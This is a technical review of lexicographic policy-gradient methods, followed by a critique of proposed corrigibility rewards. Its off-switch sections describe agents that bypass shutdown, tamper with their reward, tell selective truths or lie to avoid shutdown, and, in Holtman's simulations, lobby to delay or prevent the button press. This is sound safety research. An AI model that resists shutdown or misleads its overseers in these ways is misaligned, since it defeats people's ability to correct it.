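Suppose a policy has two parameters. The first objective has gradient $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and the second has gradient $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. A small step of size $\alpha$ in direction $d$ changes objective $i$ by about $\alpha\, g_i^\top d$. Following $g_2$ would therefore lower the first objective, since $g_1^\top g_2 = -1$. The directions that don't lower it form a half-space, $g_1^\top d \ge 0$, and the closest of them to $g_2$ is

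$$d = g_2 - \frac{g_1^\top g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\, g_1 = (0, 1)$$

A step along $(0, 1)$ leaves the first objective unchanged to first order and still improves the second. If $g_2$ had been $(1, 1)$, it would already lie in the half-space and the agent would follow it without projection.

The result equals $g_2 + \lambda g_1$ with $\lambda = 1$. Projection is therefore a weighted sum, and at each step the agent uses the smallest weight that prevents a first-order loss.

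### Cones narrower than a half-space

Tercan and Prabhu point out that real steps have finite length. Suppose the first objective is $x - \tfrac12(x^2 + y^2)$, which has gradient $(1, 0)$ at the origin. A step of 0.1 along $(0, 1)$ lowers it by 0.005, because the objective curves downwards on both sides. Any step along the edge of the half-space, however short, lowers a strictly concave objective.

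Their Lexicographic Projection Algorithm (LPA) keeps the step further from the edge by projecting onto a cone of directions within $90^\circ - \Delta$ of the higher objective's gradient. With $\Delta = 0$, the cone is the half-space. With $\Delta = 10^\circ$, the projection of $g_2$ is about $(0.14, 0.80)$. A step of 0.1 in this direction raises the first objective by about 0.011, and the second rises about two-thirds as fast as it would along $(0, 1)$.

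LPA handles objectives that have thresholds. At each step it finds the first objective below its threshold and projects that objective's gradient onto the cone of each higher-priority objective in turn. If the result lies outside any of the cones, the algorithm stops. An optional rule ignores higher-priority objectives that are well above their thresholds, so the agent can let them fall while it improves a lower one. In a test with two parameters, this rule improved the second objective from −0.580 to −0.554, but the agent's path zigzagged because it repeatedly let the first objective fall too far and then corrected itself.

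Proposition 5.1 gives LPA's guarantee when every objective is concave, so that none has a lower peak where the agent could get stuck, and $L$-smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. If the steps are small enough, each one raises the current objective without lowering any higher-priority one, until the agent reaches the current objective's maximum or a point where no direction inside all the cones improves it.

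Objectives in reinforcement learning are rarely concave in the policy's parameters. Even the probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ of choosing the better of two actions is not concave in $\theta$. Without concavity, the agent can end up at a poor local maximum. The proof that higher-priority objectives don't fall still applies, because it relies on an inequality that holds for every $L$-smooth function.

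Tercan and Prabhu combined LPA with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, and tested it on mazes of the kind that thresholded Q-learning fails to solve. In one maze, the agent had to minimize penalties first and travel time second. Seven of ten runs found a policy that succeeded in 90 percent of 100 episodes. In the other, it had to reach the goal first and avoid penalties second, and four of ten runs met the same standard. In one of the successful runs, the agent at first tried standing still to avoid penalties, which made it less likely to reach the goal, and then improved on both objectives.

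They also tested LPA on the tree of fruits with six nutrients, where thresholded Q-learning had failed. LPA found the right fruit with a suitable $\Delta$ but failed with $\Delta = 0$. This is the clearest evidence that the narrower cones help, though the results were averaged over only three runs and were sensitive to the choice of $\Delta$.

The agents used Adam, as in Skalse and colleagues' experiments, instead of the plain gradient steps in the proof. Adam's first step moves every parameter by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. If the higher objective's gradient is $(1, -2)$ and the projected direction is $(3, 1)$, their inner product is 1, so a small plain gradient step raises the higher objective. Adam's first step moves in roughly the direction $(1, 1)$, whose inner product with the gradient is −1, so the higher objective falls.

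### LPPG-RL

Qiu and colleagues designed LPPG-RL to work without thresholds or an angle to tune. Each higher-priority objective, with gradient $g_i$, restricts the update direction $d$ to the half-space $g_i^\top d \ge 0$. LPPG-RL looks for the direction within all of these half-spaces that is closest to the lowest-priority objective's gradient.

With three or more objectives, projecting onto each half-space once may not be enough. Take $g_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $g_2 = (-1, 1, 0)$ and $g_3 = (-1, -2, 1)$. Projecting $g_3$ onto the first half-space gives $(0, -2, 1)$, and projecting that onto the second gives $(-1, -1, 1)$, which harms the first objective again. LPA with $\Delta = 0$ would stop here, although $(0, 0, 1)$ improves the third objective without a first-order loss on the other two.

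LPPG-RL finds this direction with Dykstra's projection, an algorithm from the 1980s. The algorithm cycles through the half-spaces, projecting onto each in turn. Before projecting onto one again, it adds back what the previous projection onto it removed. This correction makes it converge to the closest acceptable direction. In the example, the remaining violation halves in each cycle, so about 20 cycles reduce it to one millionth, the tolerance that Qiu and colleagues used.

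They compared its speed with three general-purpose solvers on maps with different numbers of goals, each goal being a separate objective. OSQP was the fastest of the three:

| Goals | Dykstra's projection (ms) | OSQP (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 18.30 |
| 10 | 5.33 | 41.46 |
| 20 | 22.15 | 87.37 |
| 50 | 686 | 702 |
| 100 | 2,983 | 2,908 |

All the solvers found the same direction to within one part in a million, so the choice of solver affects only speed. The speed advantage is about twentyfold with one goal, almost disappears at 50 goals and is gone at 100.

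If the objectives conflict so strongly that only $d = 0$ satisfies every constraint, training stops. To avoid this, LPPG-RL draws $N$ at random before each update, from 1 to the number of objectives, and considers only the top $N$ objectives. If $d = 0$ is still the only direction that satisfies their constraints, it drops the lowest of these objectives and tries again. Some updates therefore consider only the top objective.

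### The navigation experiments

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on a 10-by-10 map with an obstacle between the start and the goals. The agent's priorities were to stay on the map, avoid the obstacle, reach the first goal and, on some maps, reach a second goal. They ran each algorithm with 10 random seeds for a million steps. LPPO is the Lagrangian policy-gradient algorithm of Skalse and colleagues, and the table shows average returns:

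| Map | Algorithm | On the map | Obstacle | First goal | Second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | LPA | 100 | −19 | 714 | |
| One goal | LPPO | 100 | −20 | 740 | |
| One goal | LPPG, no random $N$ | 100 | −12 | 704 | |
| One goal | LPPG | 98 | 0 | 427 | |
| Two goals | LPA | 98 | 0 | 631 | 246 |
| Two goals | LPPO | 100 | −10 | 753 | 382 |
| Two goals | LPPG, no random $N$ | 98 | 0 | 199 | 604 |
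| Two goals | LPPG | 96 | 0 | 587 | 459 |

On the map with one goal, only the full version of LPPG reliably avoided the obstacle. According to Qiu and colleagues, LPA and LPPO satisfied the obstacle objective early in training, then began optimizing for the goal and never found the narrow path around the obstacle. With two goals, LPA avoided the obstacle but often failed to reach the second goal, while LPPO still entered the obstacle. Qiu and colleagues attribute these failures to the difficulty of choosing LPA's thresholds and LPPO's multiplier settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the difference.

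Without the random choice of $N$, LPPG reversed the priorities of the two goals. Its agent collected most of its experience near the lower-priority goal, so it estimated the higher-priority goal's gradient poorly, and constraints based on those estimates gave that goal little protection. With random $N$, the agent kept the right order and changed its route when the researchers swapped the priorities.

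LPPG does not rank first by the strict lexicographic standard, however. On the map with one goal, the other algorithms score 100 on the top objective and LPPG scores 98, so they rank higher even though they drive through the obstacle. Qiu and colleagues attribute the two-point gap to random exploration. On the two versions of the map with two goals, LPA averages higher than LPPG on the first goal, 631 against 587 and 603 against 591, but these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. LPPG's advantage is that it completed every subtask, which is closer to meeting a set of thresholds than to maximizing in strict order.

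A test with a simulated humanoid robot gave a similar result. The robot's priorities were to stay upright, move forward and use little energy. Over five runs, LPPG scored 543 for staying upright, while an ordinary agent maximizing a weighted sum scored 571. LPPG moved forward faster, scoring 108 against 62, and used less energy. Qiu and colleagues attribute its lower score on the top priority to the random choice of $N$, which devotes only part of the training to staying upright.

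### Step sizes on the boundary

Theorem 1 states that LPPG-RL converges to a local or global lexicographic optimum. It assumes smooth objectives and a critic that learns faster than the policy, and it limits the step size to

$$\alpha \le \min_i \frac{2\, g_i^\top d}{L_i \|d\|^2}$$

In the first example, $g_1^\top d = 0$, so the limit is zero. The same happens whenever two objectives conflict, because the projection then lies on the boundary of the half-space. The proof in the appendix assumes only that the inner product is nonnegative and doesn't address the case where it is zero, yet it concludes that a small enough positive step always exists. For the objective $x - \tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$, no such step exists at the origin, because a step of $\alpha$ along $(0, 1)$ lowers the objective by $\alpha^2/2$.

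Qiu and colleagues mention that directions on the boundary can leave some objectives stuck, and they present the random choice of $N$ as the remedy. This choice lets the top objective recover in updates where $N = 1$, but steps on the boundary still lower it. The losses are small if the steps are small. With $\alpha = 0.001$, moving a distance of 1 along the boundary takes 1,000 steps and lowers the top objective by about 0.0005 in total.

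The proof has a second gap. It relies on a convergence result for agents that follow the gradient of one fixed objective, whereas LPPG-RL switches at random between directions that need not be the gradient of any single function.

Theorem 2 bounds the change in each objective after an update from policy $\pi$ to $\pi'$:

$$J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi) \ge \frac{\alpha\, g_i^\top d}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2\gamma C_i}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2}}$$

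Here $\eta$ limits how far the new policy's action probabilities may differ from the old ones, and $C_i$ is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state. When $g_i^\top d$ is positive, the first term dominates for small enough steps. On the boundary, the first term is zero and the theorem only limits the loss. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $C_i = 0.001$, the theorem allows a loss of 1.4, which guarantees nothing if the objective is a probability, because a probability cannot fall by more than 1.

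LPA's narrower cones solve the boundary problem. For two objectives whose gradients are at an angle $\phi$, Tercan and Prabhu's proof allows steps up to

$$\alpha \le \frac{2 \sin\Delta\, \|g_1\|}{L \sin(\Delta + \phi)\, \|g_2\|}$$

when the second gradient needs projecting. With the earlier gradients and $L = 1$, the limit is about 0.43 for $\Delta = 10^\circ$, 0.07 for $2^\circ$ and zero for a half-space. LPPG-RL has an optional margin too, but it works in the opposite direction, because it allows $g_i^\top d$ to be slightly negative. Requiring the inner product to exceed a positive number would have an effect like that of the cones.

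### When the top objective's gradient vanishes

The limit for LPA is also proportional to $\|g_1\|$, which is zero at the top objective's maximum. In the earlier example, where $-\theta^2$ ranks above $\theta$, the top gradient is zero at $\theta = 0$, so $g_1^\top d \ge 0$ holds for every direction. The agent can then follow the second objective, and a step of 0.1 lowers the top objective by 0.01.

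A threshold below the maximum avoids this. With a threshold of −0.01, LPA starts optimizing the second objective once $\theta$ is within 0.1 of zero. At that boundary the top objective's gradient still has size 0.2, so the cone is well defined. A designer who wants the strict order has no such margin, because the agent must protect the top objective at its maximum, where the gradient is zero.

With exact gradients, LPPG-RL would soon correct the error. At $\theta = 0.1$ the top objective's gradient is −0.2, which conflicts with the second objective's gradient. With only one parameter, no direction improves both objectives, so the agent follows the top objective and moves $\theta$ back towards zero.

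Noise makes the problem worse. If the agent's estimate of the top gradient has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, a true gradient of −0.2 looks positive about 42 percent of the time, and the constraint then lets the task gradient through in full. Assume that this error is normally distributed, that the agent knows the task gradient exactly, and that its steps are small. LPPG-RL then settles where the upward and downward moves balance:

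| Task gradient | Final $\theta$ | Loss on the top objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

A larger task reward therefore leads to a larger loss on the top objective, which a strict order is supposed to prevent. Shrinking the learning rate doesn't reduce this loss, because the moves balance at the same point. Using 100 times as much experience for each estimate cuts the error to a tenth, and the loss with a task gradient of 10 then falls from 0.20 to about 0.008.

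### Projection methods from 2026

One way to avoid the boundary is to include the top objective's gradient in every step. *DAMPER* (Ko, Goo and Hong, 2026) uses this approach to train simulated robots to move smoothly, with the ordinary task reward as the primary objective. Its update adds the projected smoothness gradient to the full task gradient and caps the length of the addition at that of the task gradient. With the earlier vectors, the version that only caps the addition moves along about $(1, 0.71)$ instead of $(0, 1)$. Ko, Goo and Hong prove that any step size below $1/L$ improves the primary objective, as long as the task gradient is not zero.

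The cap also protects the primary objective near its maximum, because the secondary objective's influence shrinks along with the primary gradient. But this can stop the agent from improving the secondary objective among solutions that are equally good on the primary one. Suppose the primary objective is $-x^2$, the secondary is $y$, and the agent starts at $x = 1$. Every point with $x = 0$ is equally good on the primary objective, so a lexicographic agent should keep increasing $y$ without limit. Under the cap, $y$ rises by at most 1, because both objectives' updates shrink to zero as $x$ approaches 0. That may be acceptable for a smoothness penalty, but it would be a serious flaw in an agent whose second objective is its whole task.

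The guarantee covers a single update on a fixed batch of data, with the critic's estimates held constant. Actual returns still fell in some tests. With TD3, a common algorithm, the average return dropped from 3,604 to 3,078 on a hopping robot and from 4,596 to 4,275 on a walking one, though both moved much more smoothly. When Ko and colleagues added the smoothness gradient without the projection that removes its harmful part, the hopping robot's return fell much further, to 317.

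They also tried projecting at every update, even when the gradients agreed, which discards helpful components along with harmful ones. This lowered the walking robot's return from 4,275 to 3,525. The method in *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) also projects at every update, making each lower-priority gradient perpendicular to all the higher-priority ones. *CORD* (2026), which trains AI agents with reinforcement learning and imitation of a teacher at the same time, mainly projects only when gradients conflict. The paper traces its half-space constraint to a 2019 method for learning new tasks without forgetting old ones.

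Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, applied projection to a language model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it to solve mathematics problems and ranked correctness above brevity. Like Ko and colleagues, they keep the primary gradient intact and add the projected secondary one. Their model had the highest average accuracy of those compared, at 66.7 percent. On one set of competition problems, it shortened the average answer from 5,698 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) to 4,613, while the other training methods cut it to about 2,500 or less. Correctness is again protected only to first order, and only before the optimizer and a separate regularization term change the step.

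*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* projects corrections to a language model's next-token probabilities instead of projecting parameter gradients. The method uses specialist models, each trained for a different quality, such as correct reasoning or brevity. A student model writes answers, and each answer goes to the specialist for the highest-priority quality that the answer lacks. Before the student learns from the specialist's corrections, the method removes any component that opposes a higher-priority specialist.

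With four specialists and models of about 30 billion parameters, the student kept about 90 percent of the specialists' gains in accuracy and correct reasoning, compared with about 57 percent for the next best method. Assigning answers by priority worked better than assigning them at random, and adding the projection further improved the top two objectives. However, the method projects onto each constraint only once, so it can leave conflicts like the one in the example with three gradients. The paper describes the method as a local heuristic and does not claim that the resulting policy is lexicographically optimal.

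## A corrigibility-first reward with proved error bounds

The algorithms described so far take the top-priority reward as given. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a specific reward for a corrigibility-first agent and bounds how often the agent misbehaves if it learns that reward imperfectly. The bound can be informative for a single decision, though it rests on strong assumptions. It applies to a sequence of decisions only if the agent gives almost no weight to the future.

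### The off-switch game

In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an AI assistant considers an action that may help or harm a person. The assistant can bypass the off switch by acting at once, shut itself down, or wait and let the person decide.

Suppose the assistant thinks the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, while shutting down is worth 0. Acting at once is then worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 if the person knows the action's true value, because they will allow it only if it is good. An uncertain assistant therefore has a reason to defer. But if the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6 - 10e$, so the assistant does better by acting at once when $e$ is above 0.4. An assistant that is sure the action is good expects to gain nothing by waiting, even if the action is actually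 bad. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* discusses this kind of weakness, where the original proof of deference no longer holds because the assistant calculates the wrong probabilities.

In a later version by Garber and colleagues, the assistant and the person each observe only part of the situation. Giving the person more information can make the assistant less willing to wait in this setting. Nayebi adapts this version, lets the assistant send messages, and rewards waiting directly, so deference no longer depends on the assistant's beliefs about the person.

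### Five components in order of priority

Nayebi designed the reward to meet five requirements from Soares and colleagues. The agent should shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the button, not cause a press itself, build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its task. The reward has five components:

| Component | Score in one round |
|---|---|
| $U_1$: deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or shutting itself down |
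| $U_2$: switch access | Minus the change in the predicted probability that the off switch works |
| $U_3$: truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise |
| $U_4$: low impact | Minus the average change in a set of auxiliary measures |
| $U_5$: task | The task utility, between $-B$ and $B$ |

The auxiliary measures range from 0 to 1. One could be the probability that somebody can switch the assistant off at the next step, and another could be whether the assistant's components and weights are unchanged. The low-impact component adapts attainable utility preservation, a 2020 method by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli that penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals.

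$U_2$ and $U_4$ measure change against a forecast of what would happen if the assistant did nothing. In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, this forecast was that the world would stay as it was. In Nayebi's latest version, from February 2026, the forecast includes changes that would happen without the assistant, so the assistant no longer loses reward when an approaching storm cuts the power to the off switch.

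The agent maximizes the weighted sum $U_A = \alpha_1 U_1 + \dots + \alpha_5 U_5$. The weights must fall from each component to the next and satisfy three further conditions:

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5 \qquad \text{(W1)}$$

$$\alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5 \qquad \text{(W2)}$$

$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5 \qquad \text{(W3)}$$

Each condition ensures that correcting one kind of misbehavior gains more reward than it could lose on the other components. An assistant that switches from acting at once to waiting gains $2\alpha_1$ on deference. At worst it loses $2\alpha_3$ on truthfulness, $\alpha_4$ on low impact and $2B\alpha_5$ on the task. Requiring the gain to exceed the total loss, and dividing both sides by two, gives W1. The same argument for replacing a lie with a true statement gives W2. W3 applies to an assistant that avoids an impact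 on the auxiliary measures, and its $c_{\min}$ must be the smallest nonzero penalty that $U_4$ can impose.

For example, if $B = 1$ and $c_{\min} = -1$, the weights 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 satisfy all three conditions.

By Theorem 1, under these conditions, every optimal policy in a single round waits for the person's decision, leaves the switch as likely to work as before, makes only true statements and has no impact on the auxiliary measures. Each optimal policy also has the highest expected task utility among the policies that do all this. The result holds however the person responds to the assistant.

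### What the single-round theorem assumes

The weight on switch access, $\alpha_2$, does not appear in W1, W2 or W3. With the example weights, an action that lowers the probability of a working switch by 0.05 loses 0.075 on $U_2$ and at most 0.025 on $U_4$, but can gain up to 0.2 from the task, so the sum alone would allow it. Nayebi's proof excludes this case by assuming that waiting never disables the switch. But waiting can lead to approval, and a person might unknowingly approve an action that damages the switch.

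The proof also assumes that the assistant always has a truthful option with no impact at all. If every useful action changes some auxiliary measure, the theorem doesn't describe what the assistant will do.

True statements can also mislead. Once the first four components are maximized, the assistant picks the true message with the highest expected task utility, given how the person is likely to respond. Suppose it knows one fact in favor of its plan and one against, and mentioning only the first raises the chance of approval from 50 to 90 percent. If the plan has no impact on the auxiliary measures, an assistant that prefers the plan to shutdown will leave out the second fact. Nayebi replies that $U_4$ blocks misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. It still allows those whose outcomes are reversible, although Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility rules out manipulation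 in general.

W3 brings back a difficulty with large weights, because $c_{\min}$ is a value gap. If $c_{\min}$ is −1, any impact changes every auxiliary measure completely. If there are ten measures and an action completely changes only one, the penalty is 0.1, and W3 requires a task weight below 0.025 instead of 0.25. If that change has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the limit falls to 0.000025.

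In the comments on Nayebi's summary post, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a reader asked for a rule against killing all humans and suggested including it in one of the top two components. Nayebi preferred to add it to the low-impact measures, arguing that such an act would destroy many options for human intervention at once. With ten measures and the example weights, the act would have to change more than four of them completely for the penalty to outweigh the largest possible gain on the task. Smaller task weights would give more protection, but the designer has to know which impacts are possible before choosing the weights.

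When $c_{\min}$ is small, one suggestion in the latest version is to round every impact up to the next multiple of some $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an impact of 0.0001 counts as 0.01, so a task weight just below 0.0025 is enough. But rounding up also magnifies noise, because an estimated impact of 0.000001 is penalized as much as a real one of 0.01. The other suggestion is to ignore impacts below a threshold $\tau$ and penalize only the excess. This doesn't guarantee a larger gap, since an impact just above $\tau$ still gets a tiny penalty.

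### A single number after all

Nayebi presents the reward as an alternative to combining all goals in one number. According to Proposition 1, no single reward stream can satisfy all five requirements across a class of environments. In these environments, shutdown gives a reward of zero forever, a tampering action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice any genuine reward, and some catastrophic states carry a positive reward. An agent that maximizes such rewards resists shutdown whenever it expects a positive total from continuing, and tampers with its reward when it can.

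However, $U_A$ is also a single number, and in the many-round version the agent maximizes its discounted sum. In the latest version, Nayebi explains that the gaps between the weights make the first four components dominate the bounded task reward, which avoids the problem in Proposition 1. In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi objected to earlier proposals because an unrestricted task reward can outweigh any finite penalty. This agrees with the earlier result that a sufficient weight exists when the range of the task reward and the value gap are known. The limit $B$ on the task reward is therefore essential. If task utility could reach 10 instead of 1, the example weights would violate W1, W2 and W3.

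The tampering part of Proposition 1 still applies to the combined reward. With the example weights, $U_A$ lies between −5.1 and 3.1. Suppose tampering sets all later rewards to 6.3 and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent then gains at least 3.2 in every later round, for a discounted total of at least 28.8 if the game never ends. Tampering lowers the agent's reward by at most 8.2 in the round when it happens, so the agent tampers.

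Splitting the reward into five components doesn't prevent this. To avoid the problem, the agent must judge tampering by its current reward, including the auxiliary measure that penalizes changes to its own values, and must not count the inflated payments as reward. An agent with a single-number reward could avoid the problem the same way. Proposition 1 therefore rules out only single-number rewards that pay for tampering.

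### The effect of errors in one round

A learning agent has only an estimate of $U_A$ and may not find the best policy even for that estimate. Theorem 2 bounds the probability of failure, which means acting or shutting down without waiting, lying, or having any impact on the auxiliary measures. The bound depends on three margins, one for each weight condition:

$$\Delta_1 = 2\left(\alpha_1 - \alpha_3 - \tfrac12\alpha_4 - B\alpha_5\right)$$

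$$\Delta_2 = 2\left(\alpha_3 - \tfrac12\alpha_4 - B\alpha_5\right)$$

$$\Delta_3 = |c_{\min}|\,\alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5$$

Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest error in the estimated reward and $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ the shortfall of the agent's policy from the best one. Then

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right)$$

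If the agent acts without waiting with probability $P$, waiting in those cases instead would raise its expected reward by at least $P\Delta_1$. A nearly optimal agent's expected reward can't rise by much, so $P$ must be small.

With the example weights, the margins are 1.3, 1.3 and 0.3, and the first factor is about 4.87. If the total error is 0.01, the probability of failure is therefore at most about 4.9 percent. Even with perfect planning, keeping the total error that low requires a reward estimate that is never off by more than 0.0025, on a scale from −5.1 to 3.1. If the total error exceeds about 0.2, the bound is above 1 and gives no guarantee.

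The low-impact margin accounts for more than two-thirds of the bound, and the margin shrinks quickly when small impacts are possible. If the smallest impact is 0.01, W3 requires a task weight below 0.0025. With a task weight of 0.001, $\Delta_3$ is 0.003 and the first factor rises to about 335. Keeping the bound below 5 percent then requires a total error below 0.00015. The largest possible task difference contributes only 0.002 to the sum, so the agent also needs accurate estimates to make progress on its task.

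According to the abstract, the agent learns each component to a given mean-squared error, but the theorem limits the largest error over all possible histories. An estimate that is wrong by 1 in one case out of a million, and otherwise exact, has a mean-squared error of 0.000001, but its largest error is 1, which makes the bound useless. Ordinary training reduces average error, so it can leave large errors in rare situations, where a designer would most want the guarantee.

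The bound is looser than necessary. The theorem measures the shortfall $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ by the true reward, so $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ already includes the harm that a bad estimate does to the policy, and the second term is redundant. A designer can usually measure the shortfall only by the estimated reward, and then a factor of 2 on $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is enough, instead of 4.

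A corrigible agent isn't necessarily beneficial. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the person approves everything. The assistant waits for approval and tells the truth, so it is corrigible, but it then takes the harmful action. Conversely, an assistant that disables its off switch and does something useful is beneficial but not corrigible.

Nayebi adds two conditions from Carey and Everitt to guarantee a benefit. The person must choose shutdown whenever the available information makes it look better than the action, and immediate shutdown must have a nonnegative expected value. If the average task utility is 0.5 when the assistant doesn't fail, the theorem guarantees an overall average of at least 0.43 with the example weights and a total error of 0.01.

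### Many rounds

Theorem 3 extends the bound to $T$ rounds with a discount factor $\gamma$. It assumes that every margin exceeds

$$\varepsilon_0 = \frac{2B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad B_{\max} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

This is the most that correcting one round could cost in all later rounds, if every component went from its best score to its worst. The theorem then gives

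$$\Pr(\text{failure in any round}) \;\le\; \left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + \frac{4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}}{1-\gamma}\right)\left(\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{1}{\Delta_j-\varepsilon_0}\right)\left(1 + \gamma^{-1} + \dots + \gamma^{-(T-1)}\right)$$

The February 2026 version keeps these conditions from the first version. The following calculations test them and are not Nayebi's.

The third margin is smaller than $\alpha_4$ because $|c_{\min}|$ is at most 1, and $B_{\max}$ is larger than $4\alpha_4$ because the first three weights are each larger than the fourth. The condition $\Delta_3 > \varepsilon_0$ therefore requires $\alpha_4 > 8\alpha_4\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which holds only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. Including the first margin lowers this limit to 1/11.

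For the example weights, the discount factor $\gamma$ must be below about 0.03, so a reward in the next round counts for less than about 3 percent of the same reward now. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon_0$ is about 1,010, while the smallest margin is 0.3.

In the first version's proof, Nayebi notes that increasing $\alpha_1$ alone cannot satisfy the condition on the first margin when $\gamma \geq 1/2$, and suggests clipping the rewards instead. However, the limit of 1/9 holds even if clipping reduces the task reward to zero. Increasing $\alpha_1$ also raises $\varepsilon_0$ but not the other two margins.

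The last factor in the bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds. This growth is slow when $\gamma$ is close to 1, but the theorem allows only values for which it is very fast. With the example weights and $\gamma = 0.02$, the results are:

| Rounds | Last factor | Total error allowed for a 5 percent bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 51 | 0.00008 |
| 3 | 2,551 | 0.0000015 |
| 5 | About 6.4 million | $6 \times 10^{-10}$ |
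| 10 | About $2 \times 10^{15}$ | $2 \times 10^{-18}$ |

Nayebi's summary post says that the failure probability degrades linearly, not exponentially. This is true as the error grows with the number of rounds fixed, but not as the number of rounds grows.

The theorem's second part concerns gradual loss of control, which Nayebi represents with a meter from 0 to 1 that rises when the agent takes risky actions. If no failure occurs, the probability that the meter ever exceeds $\lambda$ within $T$ rounds is at most $e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$. Over 100 rounds, the bound on the probability of exceeding 0.9 is 99.6 percent. This is below 100 percent, as Nayebi says, but so close to it that the bound provides almost no assurance.

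The third part guarantees a net benefit over immediate shutdown if the error is small enough. Let $g$ be the lowest expected task utility in any round without a failure. Nayebi notes that the condition is informative when $g \ge B$. Task utility never exceeds $B$, so this requires $g = B$, and the permitted error is then zero. If $g$ is lower, the permitted error is negative and no agent qualifies. The condition is this strict because the proof allows for shutdown being worth as much as $B$ in every round. If the designer knows that shutdown is worth nothing, a similar argument with 0 in place of $B$ could permit some error.

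Theorem 3 also covers agents that create other agents, but only because Nayebi defines the action of creating an agent so that the new agent inherits all five components. This definition assumes that the copying works.

### Whether the safety components look ahead

A commenter on the summary post objected that an agent maximizing expected rewards in strict order will in practice attend only to the first reward, unless it can predict that reward with certainty. Nayebi replied that $U_1$ to $U_4$ are one-step tests. For example, the agent passes the deference test by waiting, whatever happens later. Only the task reward has a long horizon, so discounting does not affect the safety components. The commenter agreed that the formalism achieves this, but thought it would be hard to build an AI system that is suitably shortsighted about the first four components.

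The agent in Theorem 3, however, maximizes the discounted sum of all five, so it isn't shortsighted about them and can have a reason to avoid shutdown. $U_1$ is 1 for waiting, −1 for acting or shutting down, and 0 otherwise. If rounds after a shutdown count as "otherwise", an agent with the example weights loses 2 points in each of them. With a discount factor of 0.9, that adds up to 18 points in a long game. By lying, the agent loses 2 points on truthfulness, plus a little on low impact if the lie makes shutdown less likely. Setting the task aside, it therefore gains from any lie that lowers the probability of shutdown by 12 percentage points. Theorem 3 doesn't cover this agent, since 0.9 is far above the permitted discount factor.

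A change to the reward would make Nayebi's reply correct. Suppose the first four components stay at their maximum after a shutdown, and the agent always has a truthful option with no impact. An agent that corrects a violation can then behave perfectly in every later round, so it loses nothing on those components. Only the task reward can favor the violation, by at most $2B\alpha_5$ per round. Every optimal policy is therefore free of violations if each margin exceeds $2B\alpha_5\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the other example weights unchanged, any task weight below 0.0025 satisfies this condition. This repair covers an agent that plans perfectly with the correct reward, but a useful bound for a learning agent would still need very small errors.

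### Checking an agent that someone has altered

None of these theorems apply if an attacker overwrites the agent's reward. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. An agent could run an arbitrary program and misbehave only if the program finishes, so such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

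Nayebi therefore recommends repeated checks over a limited number of steps, and claims that a randomized algorithm can perform them efficiently. Sampling can't establish that an agent is safe under Proposition 5, which requires the probability of a violation to be exactly zero. It can find common violations, however. If an agent misbehaves in 1 percent of runs, 300 runs have a 95 percent chance of revealing it.

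Suppose an agent guesses a solution to a logic puzzle at random and misbehaves only if the guess is right. Deciding whether this agent is safe means deciding whether the puzzle has a solution. If the proposition were true as stated, every problem in NP would have an efficient randomized algorithm, which most researchers believe is not the case. A weaker version that only requires the check to detect violations above some minimum probability would avoid this problem.

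### Holtman's corrigibility layer

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed by changing its reward, instead of ranking corrigibility above the task.

The running example is an agent that manages a car factory. Each petrol car earns a reward of 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 after that. Each electric car always earns 1. If the agent does not interfere, people press the button after six steps. At each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. In Holtman's simulations, the agent obeyed the button once people had pressed it, but it lobbied to delay the press whenever it had any lobbying power. With enough power, it prevented the press.

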